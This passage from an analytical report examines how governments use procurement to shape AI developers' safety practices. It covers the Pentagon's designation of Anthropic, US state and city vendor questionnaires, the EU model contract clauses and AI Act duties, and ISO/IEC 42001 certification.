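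The dispute also won Anthropic some support. Tillipman reports that a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store, and that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position. App rankings don't measure how many new users paid or stayed, so the gain is hard to compare with the revenue at risk. In the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, former defense secretary Leon Panetta and several technology trade groups, while only one outside brief supported the government.

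Parts of the government also remained interested in Anthropic's products. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model that it offered first for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it that month.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth mainly argued that a supplier must not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Katsas took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

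Supporters of the Pentagon also stress reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses once the military depends on its product, because commanders then cannot be sure it will work. As an example, Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Commanders could then have to wait for that call during an attack.

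This is a good reason for the military to buy a different model. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he had offered to help it move to another supplier. It is a weaker reason to call the company a security risk. Katsas answered that ending one contract would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, and the Pentagon had not explained why those rules would not be enough.

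Tillipman agrees that a supplier's contract is the wrong place to settle these questions, but she does not think the Pentagon should settle them alone. She calls the current approach "regulation by contract". The two parties negotiate in private, and they can change the rules for surveillance or targeting without public debate. The process can also be informal. Altman, for example, announced OpenAI's amendment by posting an internal memo on social media.

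Tillipman also doubts that such contracts would hold in a dispute. Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon uses "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. The parties have to write their own procedure for disputes, and no standard term covers anything they leave out. A supplier may win compensation months after a prohibited use, but neither compensation nor ending the contract undoes the use, and ending the contract may be impossible in wartime. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. Anthropic's firmer wording might therefore have protected Americans less than it appeared to.

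She wants answers from Congress and the courts. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used and would change the meaning of "any lawful use". If Congress banned the use of AI to compile profiles of Americans without a warrant, for example, every contract with that term would exclude the practice, and no developer would have to risk its business by insisting on the limit. Amodei's complaint that the law has not kept up with AI is also an argument for legislation. But Congress could adopt weaker limits than Anthropic's, or none, and until it acts the executive will keep interpreting the existing law.

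### What the Pentagon's threat achieved

The Pentagon got much of what it wanted. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before anyone threatened to designate it. OpenAI then agreed to allow any lawful use, although it kept its filters. The Pentagon's only failure was that it could not get Anthropic to drop its last two limits.

By refusing, Anthropic put at risk a contract worth at most $100 million a year on average. The full set of sanctions threatened to cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", at least 20 times as much, because the government tried to end Anthropic's business with every company that sells to the military, as well as with the government itself. Anthropic still refused. It had told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company, so perhaps no realistic commercial threat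 would have changed its decision.

The Pentagon had to accept a delay in changing suppliers. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and demanded that Anthropic keep providing the model in the meantime. Tillipman cites reports that Claude was helping to propose targets in Iran and that commanders had come to depend on it. The public record does not show what replacing Claude cost.

Henderson warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, similarly complains of uncertainty for contractors. The risk to other developers extends beyond contract terms, because the majority treated the way Anthropic trains Claude as a form of manipulation, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests,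 such as help with biological weapons. A defense secretary would still have to find that excluding a developer was necessary for national security, but the court deferred heavily to Hegseth on that point.

The 2018 law would be harder to use to promote safety. It might allow the government to exclude a developer whose security was so poor that a foreign power could tamper with its model, since that is a risk of sabotage. But a developer that skips tests for dangerous capabilities is not manipulating its product to deny anyone its use. The law therefore gives the Pentagon a stronger threat against a developer whose model refuses too many requests than against one whose model refuses too few.

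## What US states and cities ask AI vendors, and what vendors answer

American cities and states mostly buy finished AI products, such as a chatbot for residents or a tool that checks building permits, often from firms that built them on another company's model. So they cannot threaten an AI company the way the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. When the city of San José asked vendors about privacy and their use of data, the vendors hesitated to answer. City staff learned that other governments had the same trouble and proposed working together.

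### The GovAI Coalition and its FactSheet

About 50 agencies attended the GovAI Coalition's first meeting in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The group published its first templates the following March. By August 2025, it counted more than 850 public agencies as members.

One of those templates is the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a questionnaire with 23 questions that vendors answer in their own words. Vendors must describe the data they used to train the system and confirm that they obtained all of it legally. They must also give current scores on the performance measures they use and list the conditions in which the system performs poorly. One question reads, "What biases does the tool exhibit and how does it handle that bias?" Vendors must also say whether a customer can stay on the old model after an update, whether anyone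 has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study.

Good answers to the form would help a city decide whether a permit tool works, but they would reveal little about developer safety practices. The form has no questions about tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights or serious failures other customers have had. A vendor can also answer the question about its model with a general description such as "large language model", without naming the company that trained it.

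An agency can require the form from every bidder or use it only in early talks. The coalition keeps completed forms in a registry that agencies can search for products. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the form, according to Kuehnert and colleagues' April 2026 study of vendors' answers.

### What the completed forms contained

The researchers collected 39 forms that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. They also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the forms separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, then settled their disagreements by discussion. An answer earned one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for a substantive disclosure.

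Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, but only 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score for this. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score, 10 the middle score and 7 the top score. One vendor in the lowest group disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". A vendor of permit-review software did better, saying it had used old project files from municipal permit departments. But it didn't name the municipalities, so a city could not judge whether their files resembled its own.

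The answers about performance were no better. Vendors gave no results in 21 of the forms, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy in internal testing but did not describe the test. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so agencies could not compare products on the same questions. Other vendors cited business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time staff spend writing reports, which is useful for a department head to know but doesn't show whether the tool gets facts right.

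These scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true, so a vendor that invented a precise figure could outscore an honest one that wrote vaguely. The vendors in the study also chose to submit a form to the coalition, and those that didn't may well disclose less.

### Why vendors held back and agencies could not use more

Many vendors understandably treated the form as an advertisement, since the registry may be the first place a customer sees their product. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. A company that is advertising has little reason to say much about its system's failures.

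Vendors also assume that anything they write to a public agency can become public under freedom of information laws. One warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Small firms without a legal department worried about this most. Firms that build on the same model compete partly on how they instruct and adapt it, and these are the details they least want to publish. Some keep even basic results secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a seller of translation software that refused to tell an agency how accurate its product was, saying the figure was proprietary, although the agency had to compare the product with rival bids.

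Vendors also lacked some information that only the underlying model's developer could provide. Some used the FactSheet to state where their own responsibility ended. Others proposed that the coalition add standard options for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". With a tick-box, a city would at least know which model it was getting. The coalition could also ask OpenAI to answer the questions about GPT once, for every vendor that uses it. That would be the coalition's most direct way to reach a developer. The interviews don't show how a large developer would respond, because none of the nine vendor participants worked for a company with more than 200 staff.

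More detail would not have helped every agency. Vendors and officials told the researchers that public bodies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. One official cared only about how the AI would solve the problem, not how it worked. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, so each agency must judge for itself whether a claim of "high accuracy" is meaningful.

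Purchasing law can also limit how governments vet vendors. In a published Q&A from the GovAI Coalition, a participant from Portland said the city's procurement staff had advised that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of rules on transparency and fairness to vendors. Officials there may have to be careful about questioning one company more closely than its rivals.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful as the start of a working relationship. One agency official recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The two then improved the system together. Agencies can also follow up on vague answers. If a vendor writes that people review its outputs for bias, the agency can ask who those people are and what they look for. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based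 on FactSheets alone, and they want agencies to add independent audits, trials and their own tests.

This is sensible advice for an agency with time to follow it. But if a vendor explains its weaknesses on a call because it fears the public record, the next city can't read about them. Candour also matters less if the agency has already committed to the product. There seem to be no public reports of a city or state dropping a vendor, paying more or delaying a purchase because of a poor FactSheet.

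### Purchases that escape the questions

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson and Dotan (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven cities. They found that decades-old purchasing laws and habits largely determine which AI a city buys and who makes decisions about it. Cities wrote those rules for other kinds of goods, but they also determine when an AI purchase gets a formal review. Without that review, a vendor may never receive a questionnaire.

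A free trial can avoid that review, as can the subscriptions and small purchases that *Fairness Theatre* describes. Because the city pays nothing, its purchasing office may never hear of the trial. By the time the vendor sends a bill, staff may not want to give the product up.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI purchases that states and cities make without asking the vendor any questions. Counting them would be hard because an employee who signs up for a free chatbot may leave no contract, and an AI feature added in a software update may not be recorded as an AI purchase.

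Formal contracts often contain little about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of their provisions were standard boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3% of provisions, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%. These percentages may slightly understate the contracts' protections, because one strong audit clause in a long contract would barely change them. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an agency that leaves out a right to test the system may wait years for another chance to ask for it.

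The Federation recommends that states require a fact sheet before awarding or renewing a contract. This requirement would stop vendors from ignoring the form but would not make their answers more informative. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that the same incentives may weaken mandatory disclosure too.

### What California writes into its contracts

California used to require bidders to complete a form disclosing their use of generative AI, but it has dropped the requirement. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) required them to list every generative AI model in their product, with its version, size and owner. Bidders that left out the information risked disqualification, so the state could learn which developers' models its suppliers used.

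In 2025 the California Department of General Services replaced the form with a written notice. *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) requires bidders to tell the state if they will supply generative AI, or use it in a way that will materially affect a state system, the risk to the state or the work under the contract. The buying agency's chief information officer then assesses the risk. Departments can still ask for more. For example, CalRecycle, the state's recycling department, asks about the model and version in its *GenAI Reporting & Questionnaire* (2025).

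California agencies can buy generative AI for ordinary office uses that the state considers low-risk after filling in a short form with ready-made categories (California Department of Technology, *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms*). If the risk assessment and a consultation with the technology department point to moderate or high risk, the contract must include extra terms (State of California, *GenAI disclosure and contract language*).

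Those extra terms are demanding. Under the California Department of Technology's *Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), a contractor must measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of the training data over time, and must give the state both the measurements and the data on request. The state may also audit the data after reasonable notice. The California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, a version of the state's general AI clause, defines training data as anything used to train, tune, test or validate the system.

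Read literally, this means that a small firm selling a product built on GPT must give California the data OpenAI used to train GPT. The firm does not have that data and has no power to get it. The extra terms contain no flow-down clause, so the firm does not have to ask OpenAI to agree to them. It could ask the state to approve an exception, or sign and hope that nobody invokes the term. The term would bind the developer, which holds the data, only if the state contracted with it directly.

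The general clause mostly protects the state as a customer. For example, a contractor needs written permission to train AI on the state's non-public data and is liable if false output from the system harms the work the contractor delivers.

### Executive order N-5-26

On March 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered his administration to look for ways to vet AI vendors more closely. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) described the order as raising the bar for AI companies that want the state's business. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) does not yet require vendors to show anything.

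It gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new "certifications" to the governor. Companies would "attest to and explain" how they protect public safety and prevent misuse of their technology. The order lists three subjects that the certifications should cover:

- illegal content, such as sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented
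- harmful bias in models
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance

Despite the name, these would be attestations, since the order does not mention an outside auditor. A company would have to explain its safeguards as well as sign, so officials could question its explanation. The list is open-ended, so the departments could add tests for dangerous capabilities under the heading of public safety. But they can only make recommendations to the governor, and the state may use those only where existing purchasing law allows.

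A separate instruction required the Government Operations Agency, which oversees both departments, to recommend changes that would keep state bodies from hiring companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. With those changes, a supplier could lose state business because of how it treated people other than the buyer, but only after a court had ruled against it.

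Both sets of recommendations were due July 28, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026). By early December the state did not appear to have published any new certification. The departments may have reported to the governor privately, since the order does not require them to publish their advice.

Commentators have read the order differently. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that vendors must meet California's standard or lose a market they cannot afford to leave. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest in its ambition". This is closer to the text, because the state has not written the standard and so no vendor can lose business for failing it.

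The order has a more direct effect on how the state responds to federal purchasing decisions. If the federal government designates a company as a supply chain risk, California's chief information security officer must review the decision. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company. Bloomberg Government connects this provision to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and considers it the most consequential part of the order. But the provision covers "new" designations, and Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic four weeks earlier, so it is not clear that the review extends to Anthropic's designation.

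California can choose its own suppliers, but it cannot lift a federal designation. A contractor that worked for both the state and the Pentagon would still have to keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the designation covers. Sales to the state could offset a little of what a developer loses by refusing a federal demand, but they would have to be enormous to make up for losses of the size Anthropic forecast.

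The order does not require vendors to break any federal contract term. The federal neutrality rules address ideological slant, while California asks vendors to describe their safeguards against harmful bias. One company could satisfy both, unless a federal official decided that a particular safeguard was ideological.

### Whether any demand reaches the developer

So far, state and city demands mostly apply only to the firm that packages the model. The coalition's questions go to whoever sells the product, and California's contract terms bind the contractor. A developer that sells directly to a city or state has to deal with these demands itself, but most of the demands concern data, accuracy and bias in the product. California's planned certifications could have wider effects, because a developer's filters against sexual images of children normally protect people outside the state government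 too. A firm that only resold the model could write that it relied on the developer's filters.

The small sums at stake also explain why a developer can ignore a single buyer. The median value of more than 600 state AI contracts in a 2023 dataset was about $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Suppose the seller spends a tenth of that on access to a developer's model, and the developer keeps 40% of the payment as profit. Losing the contract would then cost the developer $40,000 in profit, which would not pay for much safety testing.

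If each of the coalition's 850 agencies had a contract like this and all of them were ready to leave, the developer could lose $34 million. Avoiding that loss could justify a substantial testing programme. But the members have agreed on a set of questions without agreeing which answers they would reject. If the developer expected only one agency in ten to leave, its expected loss would be $3.4 million.

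Cooperative purchasing could make a joint threat more realistic. One state runs the competition and negotiates a contract, and other governments buy on the same terms. A safety condition in such a contract would cover many buyers at once, but omitting it would leave them all without that protection. The Federation warns that cooperative contracts can lock many governments into the same poor terms.

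Newsom turned to legislation to change what developers do in their own laboratories. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed in September, mentions the March order in its preamble but gives no instructions about purchasing. In it, he asks for advice on placing independent inspectors inside developers' laboratories, requiring a verified way to shut down the most advanced models, and making companies report incidents in which they lose control of a model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting proposals in November. They include state safety standards and independent testing during training, development and use, and would apply to developers whether or not they sold anything to the state.

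Such laws could also make the purchasing questions easier to answer. California must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by May 2027. If those organisations examine the leading models and developers release the findings, a city could ask any vendor for the report on the model behind its product. A ten-person vendor could supply that report without knowing how the developer trained the model.

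## Model contract clauses for public buyers in the European Union

European cities have as much trouble as American ones getting useful answers from AI vendors, but they can start from the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which give a public buyer wide rights to documents, data and audits. European purchasing law limits what else the buyer may demand, because each condition must concern the product rather than the supplier's general conduct. The EU's AI Act does regulate general conduct, by imposing safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models whether or not a public body buys from them.

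### From Amsterdam to a common text

The city of Amsterdam wrote some of the earliest standard contract terms for algorithms bought by a government, so that it could inspect the systems and explain their decisions to residents. Jeroen Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, later drafted a European version that followed the proposed AI Act. According to Eurocities, a network of large cities, public buyers discussed the text at two roundtables after a first version circulated in April 2023. The European Commission offered the revised clauses to public bodies that September in *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI*.

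The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the current version, came out on March 5, 2025, after the EU had adopted the AI Act. It provides a full text for high-risk systems, a light text for other systems, and a commentary on how to use them. Translations followed, but by early December 2026 there was no sign of a newer version.

The Act treats a system as high-risk if, for example, it helps decide who receives welfare benefits, a job or a university place. A chatbot that tells residents when the city collects their rubbish would normally not be high-risk.

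The clauses are voluntary. The full text, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), describes itself as a working document that does not reflect the Commission's official position. It is a schedule to a larger contract, so the buyer has to settle matters such as price and general liability elsewhere.

### What the full clauses add to the AI Act

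According to the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, the commentary acknowledges that the clauses largely follow the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The main additions give the customer rights that the Act reserves for regulators or gives to no one.

| Subject | What the supplier must do | Compared with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Same duty, plus tests in the buyer's own environment on request |
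| Data governance | Use suitable data and check them for bias | Same duty, plus rights for the buyer to use and receive the data |
| Technical documentation | Hand over records of design, training and tests | The Act requires such records, but for regulators |
| Logs | Build a system that records events automatically | Same duty, plus handover of the logs and optional live access |
| Transparency | Make the output clear enough for the buyer to interpret | Same duty |
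| Human oversight | Let staff override or stop the system | Same duty |
| Accuracy and security | Reach the levels and take the measures listed in the annexes | Same duty, but the buyer can set its own levels |
| Explanation of decisions (optional) | Help the buyer explain a decision to the person affected | The Act places this duty on the buyer |
| Audit | Admit the buyer's auditors | New |

Suppose a city buys a system that helps its staff assess applications for housing benefit. Under the Act, the supplier must give the city instructions for use but can reserve the full technical documentation for regulators. Under the clauses, the city receives both, in enough detail for an outside expert to judge whether the system complies. The documentation must describe any pre-trained model from another company and its licence, so the city should learn which developer's model it is using. A vendor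 can leave that information out of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

If the city refuses an application, the applicant may ask why. The optional clause on explanations obliges the supplier to provide the technical information the city needs to answer. The city can extend this obligation to the source code and the data used to develop the system. It may share the information with the applicant where necessary.

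The audit clause is the most demanding of the additions. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial change to the system. The supplier must make staff available for interviews, open its premises and show how it manages risks. If the auditors find a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the auditors' conclusions. It pays for the auditor and, unless the audit reveals a breach, covers the supplier's reasonable costs.

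For the rest of the work, the supplier gets no extra fee unless the parties agree on one. The supplier can raise its price instead, and the buyer may not be able to tell how much of the increase pays for the clauses.

The supplier still decides whether the risks that remain after its precautions are acceptable, and it assesses for itself whether the system conforms to the clauses. The annexes for accuracy levels and security measures are blank, so a city without technical staff may not know what to write in them. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the 2023 clause on accuracy and security an "empty shell" for this reason. The 2025 version gives examples of attacks the supplier should consider, including tampering with a pre-trained model, but still leaves the buyer to specify the measures.

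The data clauses also fit language models badly. According to a drafting note, they were written for cases where the supplier or a subcontractor has full access to the data used to develop the system. A small firm that pays to use an OpenAI model does not have that access. The contract can exempt particular data from the handover, but the supplier's duties on transparency and explanation still apply in full. Like California's terms, the clauses do not require suppliers to pass their obligations on to subcontractors.

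Few of these terms apply to developers' safety practices. The risk clause covers the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A city could argue that this includes a resident who tries to get dangerous instructions from its chatbot. The clause does not cover a criminal who uses the same underlying model through another company's product, or a thief who steals the model's weights.

### Why the clauses matter before the law applies

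Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, benefits and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Until those dates, even a clause that only repeats the Act adds to the supplier's obligations. If the city signs a contract for its housing benefit system in January 2027, the clauses can bind the supplier from delivery, months before the Act does. The postponement probably also makes suppliers less willing to sign, because the law will no longer require the same work soon.

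The Act will not impose most of these duties for systems that are not high-risk. The light version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2025), puts many of them into the contract instead. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* lists risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity among the subjects the clauses cover. Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases of AI to fall under the light version, and worried that buyers and suppliers might classify a system as lower-risk to avoid the fuller terms.

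Commenting on the 2023 version, the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that it was unclear why a supplier would accept duties far beyond what legislation required, and it predicted heavy negotiation. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the 2025 commentary concedes that the approach may not always be proportionate. That concession is fair for a tool that drafts newsletters, but less convincing for a chatbot that advises thousands of people on their benefits, where a wrong answer can cost someone money even though a human makes the formal decision.

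### The link to the subject matter

Directive 2014/24/EU, the main European law on public purchasing, applies to contracts above certain values. It lets a buyer consider social and environmental matters as well as price, but every award criterion and contract condition must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. Criteria and conditions can cover how the supplier makes the product, even if the method doesn't physically change it. The Directive's preamble rules out those about "general corporate policy". A school may therefore require that its coffee be fair-trade, but not that the coffee company run its whole business responsibly.

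The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2003, in *EVN and Wienstrom*. An Austrian authority buying electricity based 45% of the marks on how much renewable power a bidder could supply beyond the authority's own expected use. The court accepted that a buyer could prefer renewable power and give that preference a 45% weight, but it rejected this criterion because the extra power would go to other customers. It also held that a buyer must be able to check the claims it rewards.

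Suppose a city wants an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits, and one bidder would build it on a developer's newest model. The city would like the developer to test all its frontier models (its most capable ones) for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

A condition covering all those models would probably be unlawful, because the city is paying for a service that runs on only one of them. How the developer tests the others is part of its general policy. As with the Austrian electricity, the benefit would go to other customers and the public. A losing bidder could challenge the award, and the city might have to run the competition again.

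The city can safely require tests of the assistant itself, for example of whether residents can trick it into revealing someone else's file or explaining how to make a poison.

It is harder to say whether the city could demand the results of weapons tests on the underlying model, and no court appears to have decided the point. The city could argue that training and testing are part of how the developer produces the model. A bidder could answer that biological weapons have nothing to do with benefits advice and that the demand is out of proportion to a small contract. The city's argument would be stronger if anyone could type anything into the assistant than if only trained staff used it.

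If the city won that argument, the legal limit would matter less than it first seems, because testing a model for one customer also covers other customers who use it. A contract that included updates could require new tests for each version the city received. But the city still couldn't set conditions for models that the developer sold only to others or kept for its own researchers, and it couldn't require company-wide measures such as a safety committee on the board.

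The OMB memos and the GSA clause contain no equivalent of this rule for American agencies, but a European city would face it no matter how large its budget.

### The proposed procurement regulation

On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the 2014 Directive and two related ones. An earlier leaked draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on Public Procurement*, says that authorities have interpreted the required link in conflicting ways. The draft would allow "directly or indirectly" linked conditions, giving examples such as energy-efficient production and fair wages for the workers who carry out the contract. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* concludes that this wording would settle any remaining doubt about criteria for a supplier's supply chain.

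The clearer wording would help the city defend a demand for tests on the model it was buying. But the draft still excludes general corporate policy, so a demand covering all the developer's models would remain unlawful. The published proposal may change even less. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *EU Public Procurement Act takes a step toward fairness* (2026) criticizes it for keeping the link requirement largely unchanged.

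The proposal would also make buyers give quality at least 30% of the marks in most competitions, unless they explain how they will secure quality in another way (Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026)). Buyers could award some of those marks for safety evidence, but they may also use them for environmental goals, innovation or a preference for European suppliers. If price counts for 70 marks and safety evidence for 5, a common formula gives the cheapest bid all 70 price marks and the others proportionally fewer. A bidder with no safety evidence could then make up the 5 marks by charging about 7% less than a rival that earned all 5.

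The draft regulation's new chapter on security might give buyers another option. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* describes rules for excluding a supplier or ending a contract on security grounds. A government might use these rules, like the American law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, against a developer with poor security or one whose limits on use it disliked. But McCann FitzGerald expects the security ground for exclusion to be hard to apply consistently, because officials could rely on broad assessments of risk rather than proven misconduct.

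The proposed rules will not help buyers soon. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* describes adoption before late 2027 as unlikely, and the rules would apply two years after entering into force.

### What the AI Act requires of developers directly

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. A developer must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data, adopt a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on its model.

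Developers of the most powerful models have to do more. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These safety duties apply to every such model that the developer puts on the EU market, and they go further than a city could lawfully demand in a contract for a chatbot.

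The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for a written framework for managing the most serious risks, including biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. The developer must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

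Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, which makes the loss of a €200,000 city contract trivial.

A buyer can still help by asking for evidence. The firm that builds the city's assistant has a legal right to some information from the developer, including the model's intended tasks and the type and origin of its training data. The model contract clauses oblige the firm to document the system for the city, so some of this information should reach the city without a flow-down clause. But the developer does not have to give the firm its results on dangerous capabilities. It sends those to the AI Office, which must respect trade secrets.

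The city could ask the developer, through the bidder, for a copy of its report on the model or any summary it has published. Because this request concerns the model in the product, it is much more likely to satisfy the link rule than a question about the developer's whole business. The developer could refuse to release the full report, and the city would have to decide whether to reject an otherwise good bid. Requiring the developer to have signed the Code would be riskier, because the Code is voluntary and developers may prove compliance with the Act in other ways. A bidder could more easily supply an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it does not show that a particular model complies.

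System prompts are the standing instructions that a developer or vendor gives a model. Both the Code and Trump's order on "woke AI" treat them as something that officials can inspect or regulate. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims about whether system prompts reliably control a model. A city that reads a prompt forbidding medical advice therefore still has to test whether the assistant gives such advice.

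### Whether buyers use the clauses

The European Commission's *Procurement of AI* page invites public bodies to try the clauses and report back. There seem to be no published results from these trials, no list of authorities that have adopted the clauses, and no identified tender in which a large model developer accepted or rejected them. Some cities may use the clauses without announcing it, because contracts often stay private and a buyer can copy a few paragraphs without naming the source.

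In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that public buyers rarely turn principles such as transparency and human oversight into explicit requirements, and so leave the design to vendors. The paper is conceptual and does not count tenders. If their argument is right, many buyers are not using the parts of the clauses that suppliers should find easiest to accept.

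Large developers have good reasons to insist on their own terms. A company that accepted the audit clause from 300 cities could face 300 inspections a year, each with its own questions and deadline, so it would probably offer every city the same report instead. A city that wanted more would have to turn down a product its staff wanted. No city is publicly known to have turned down a product, paid more or waited because of the clauses.

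Developers would find it harder to refuse public buyers that acted together. Public purchases of all kinds amount to around 15% of the EU's GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. But under the commentary, buyers are to choose provisions case by case, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains, and each buyer fills in the annexes for itself. This suits the variety of systems that cities buy, but a developer can receive different demands from each city.

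The audit clause is a partial solution, because it lets a buyer appoint an independent auditor and publish the auditor's conclusions. Several cities using the same AI model could share the cost of one audit, and the developer would have to admit only one team. The developer would still have to agree to the audit, since most of the cities buy through another company.

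## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as a condition of sale

A developer can show the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to every buyer instead of admitting each one's auditors. The certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI, within limits that the company chose, but not that any model is safe. Microsoft requires outside checks from its own AI suppliers and accepts the certificate as one way to provide them.

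### How the standard works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard for companies that develop or use AI.

Under the standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), a company first decides what its management system will cover. The "organization" that seeks a certificate can be part of a larger company, so a developer may certify a single division or product. The developer must consider the law, its contracts and the expectations of customers and other people affected, but it decides which of those expectations the system will address.

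The company then sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses how each risk could affect the company, individuals and society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. It must also assess how each AI system could affect people and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A developer should therefore consider whether its chatbot might explain how to make a poison.

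Next the company chooses controls, which are measures to reduce the risks. It compares its choices with the reference list in Annex A of the standard to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and adds controls of its own if it needs them. The list has 38 controls in nine areas, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by 365agents, which sells AI voice agents. The areas include data, the life cycle of an AI system, and relations with suppliers and customers.

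The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each control. It may exclude a control if, for example, its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. Managers then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. After that, the company has to monitor the system, audit it internally, review the results and correct failures.

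The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Suppose two developers test whether their models help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and each model gives usable help in 3 of 200 attempts. The first developer's criteria allow up to 5, so it releases the model. The second developer's criteria allow none, so it delays the release and retrains the model. Both can hold the same certificate if they followed their own procedures. An auditor could question the first developer's reasoning, but could not cite a limit in the standard that its model had exceeded.

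### What the outside auditor checks

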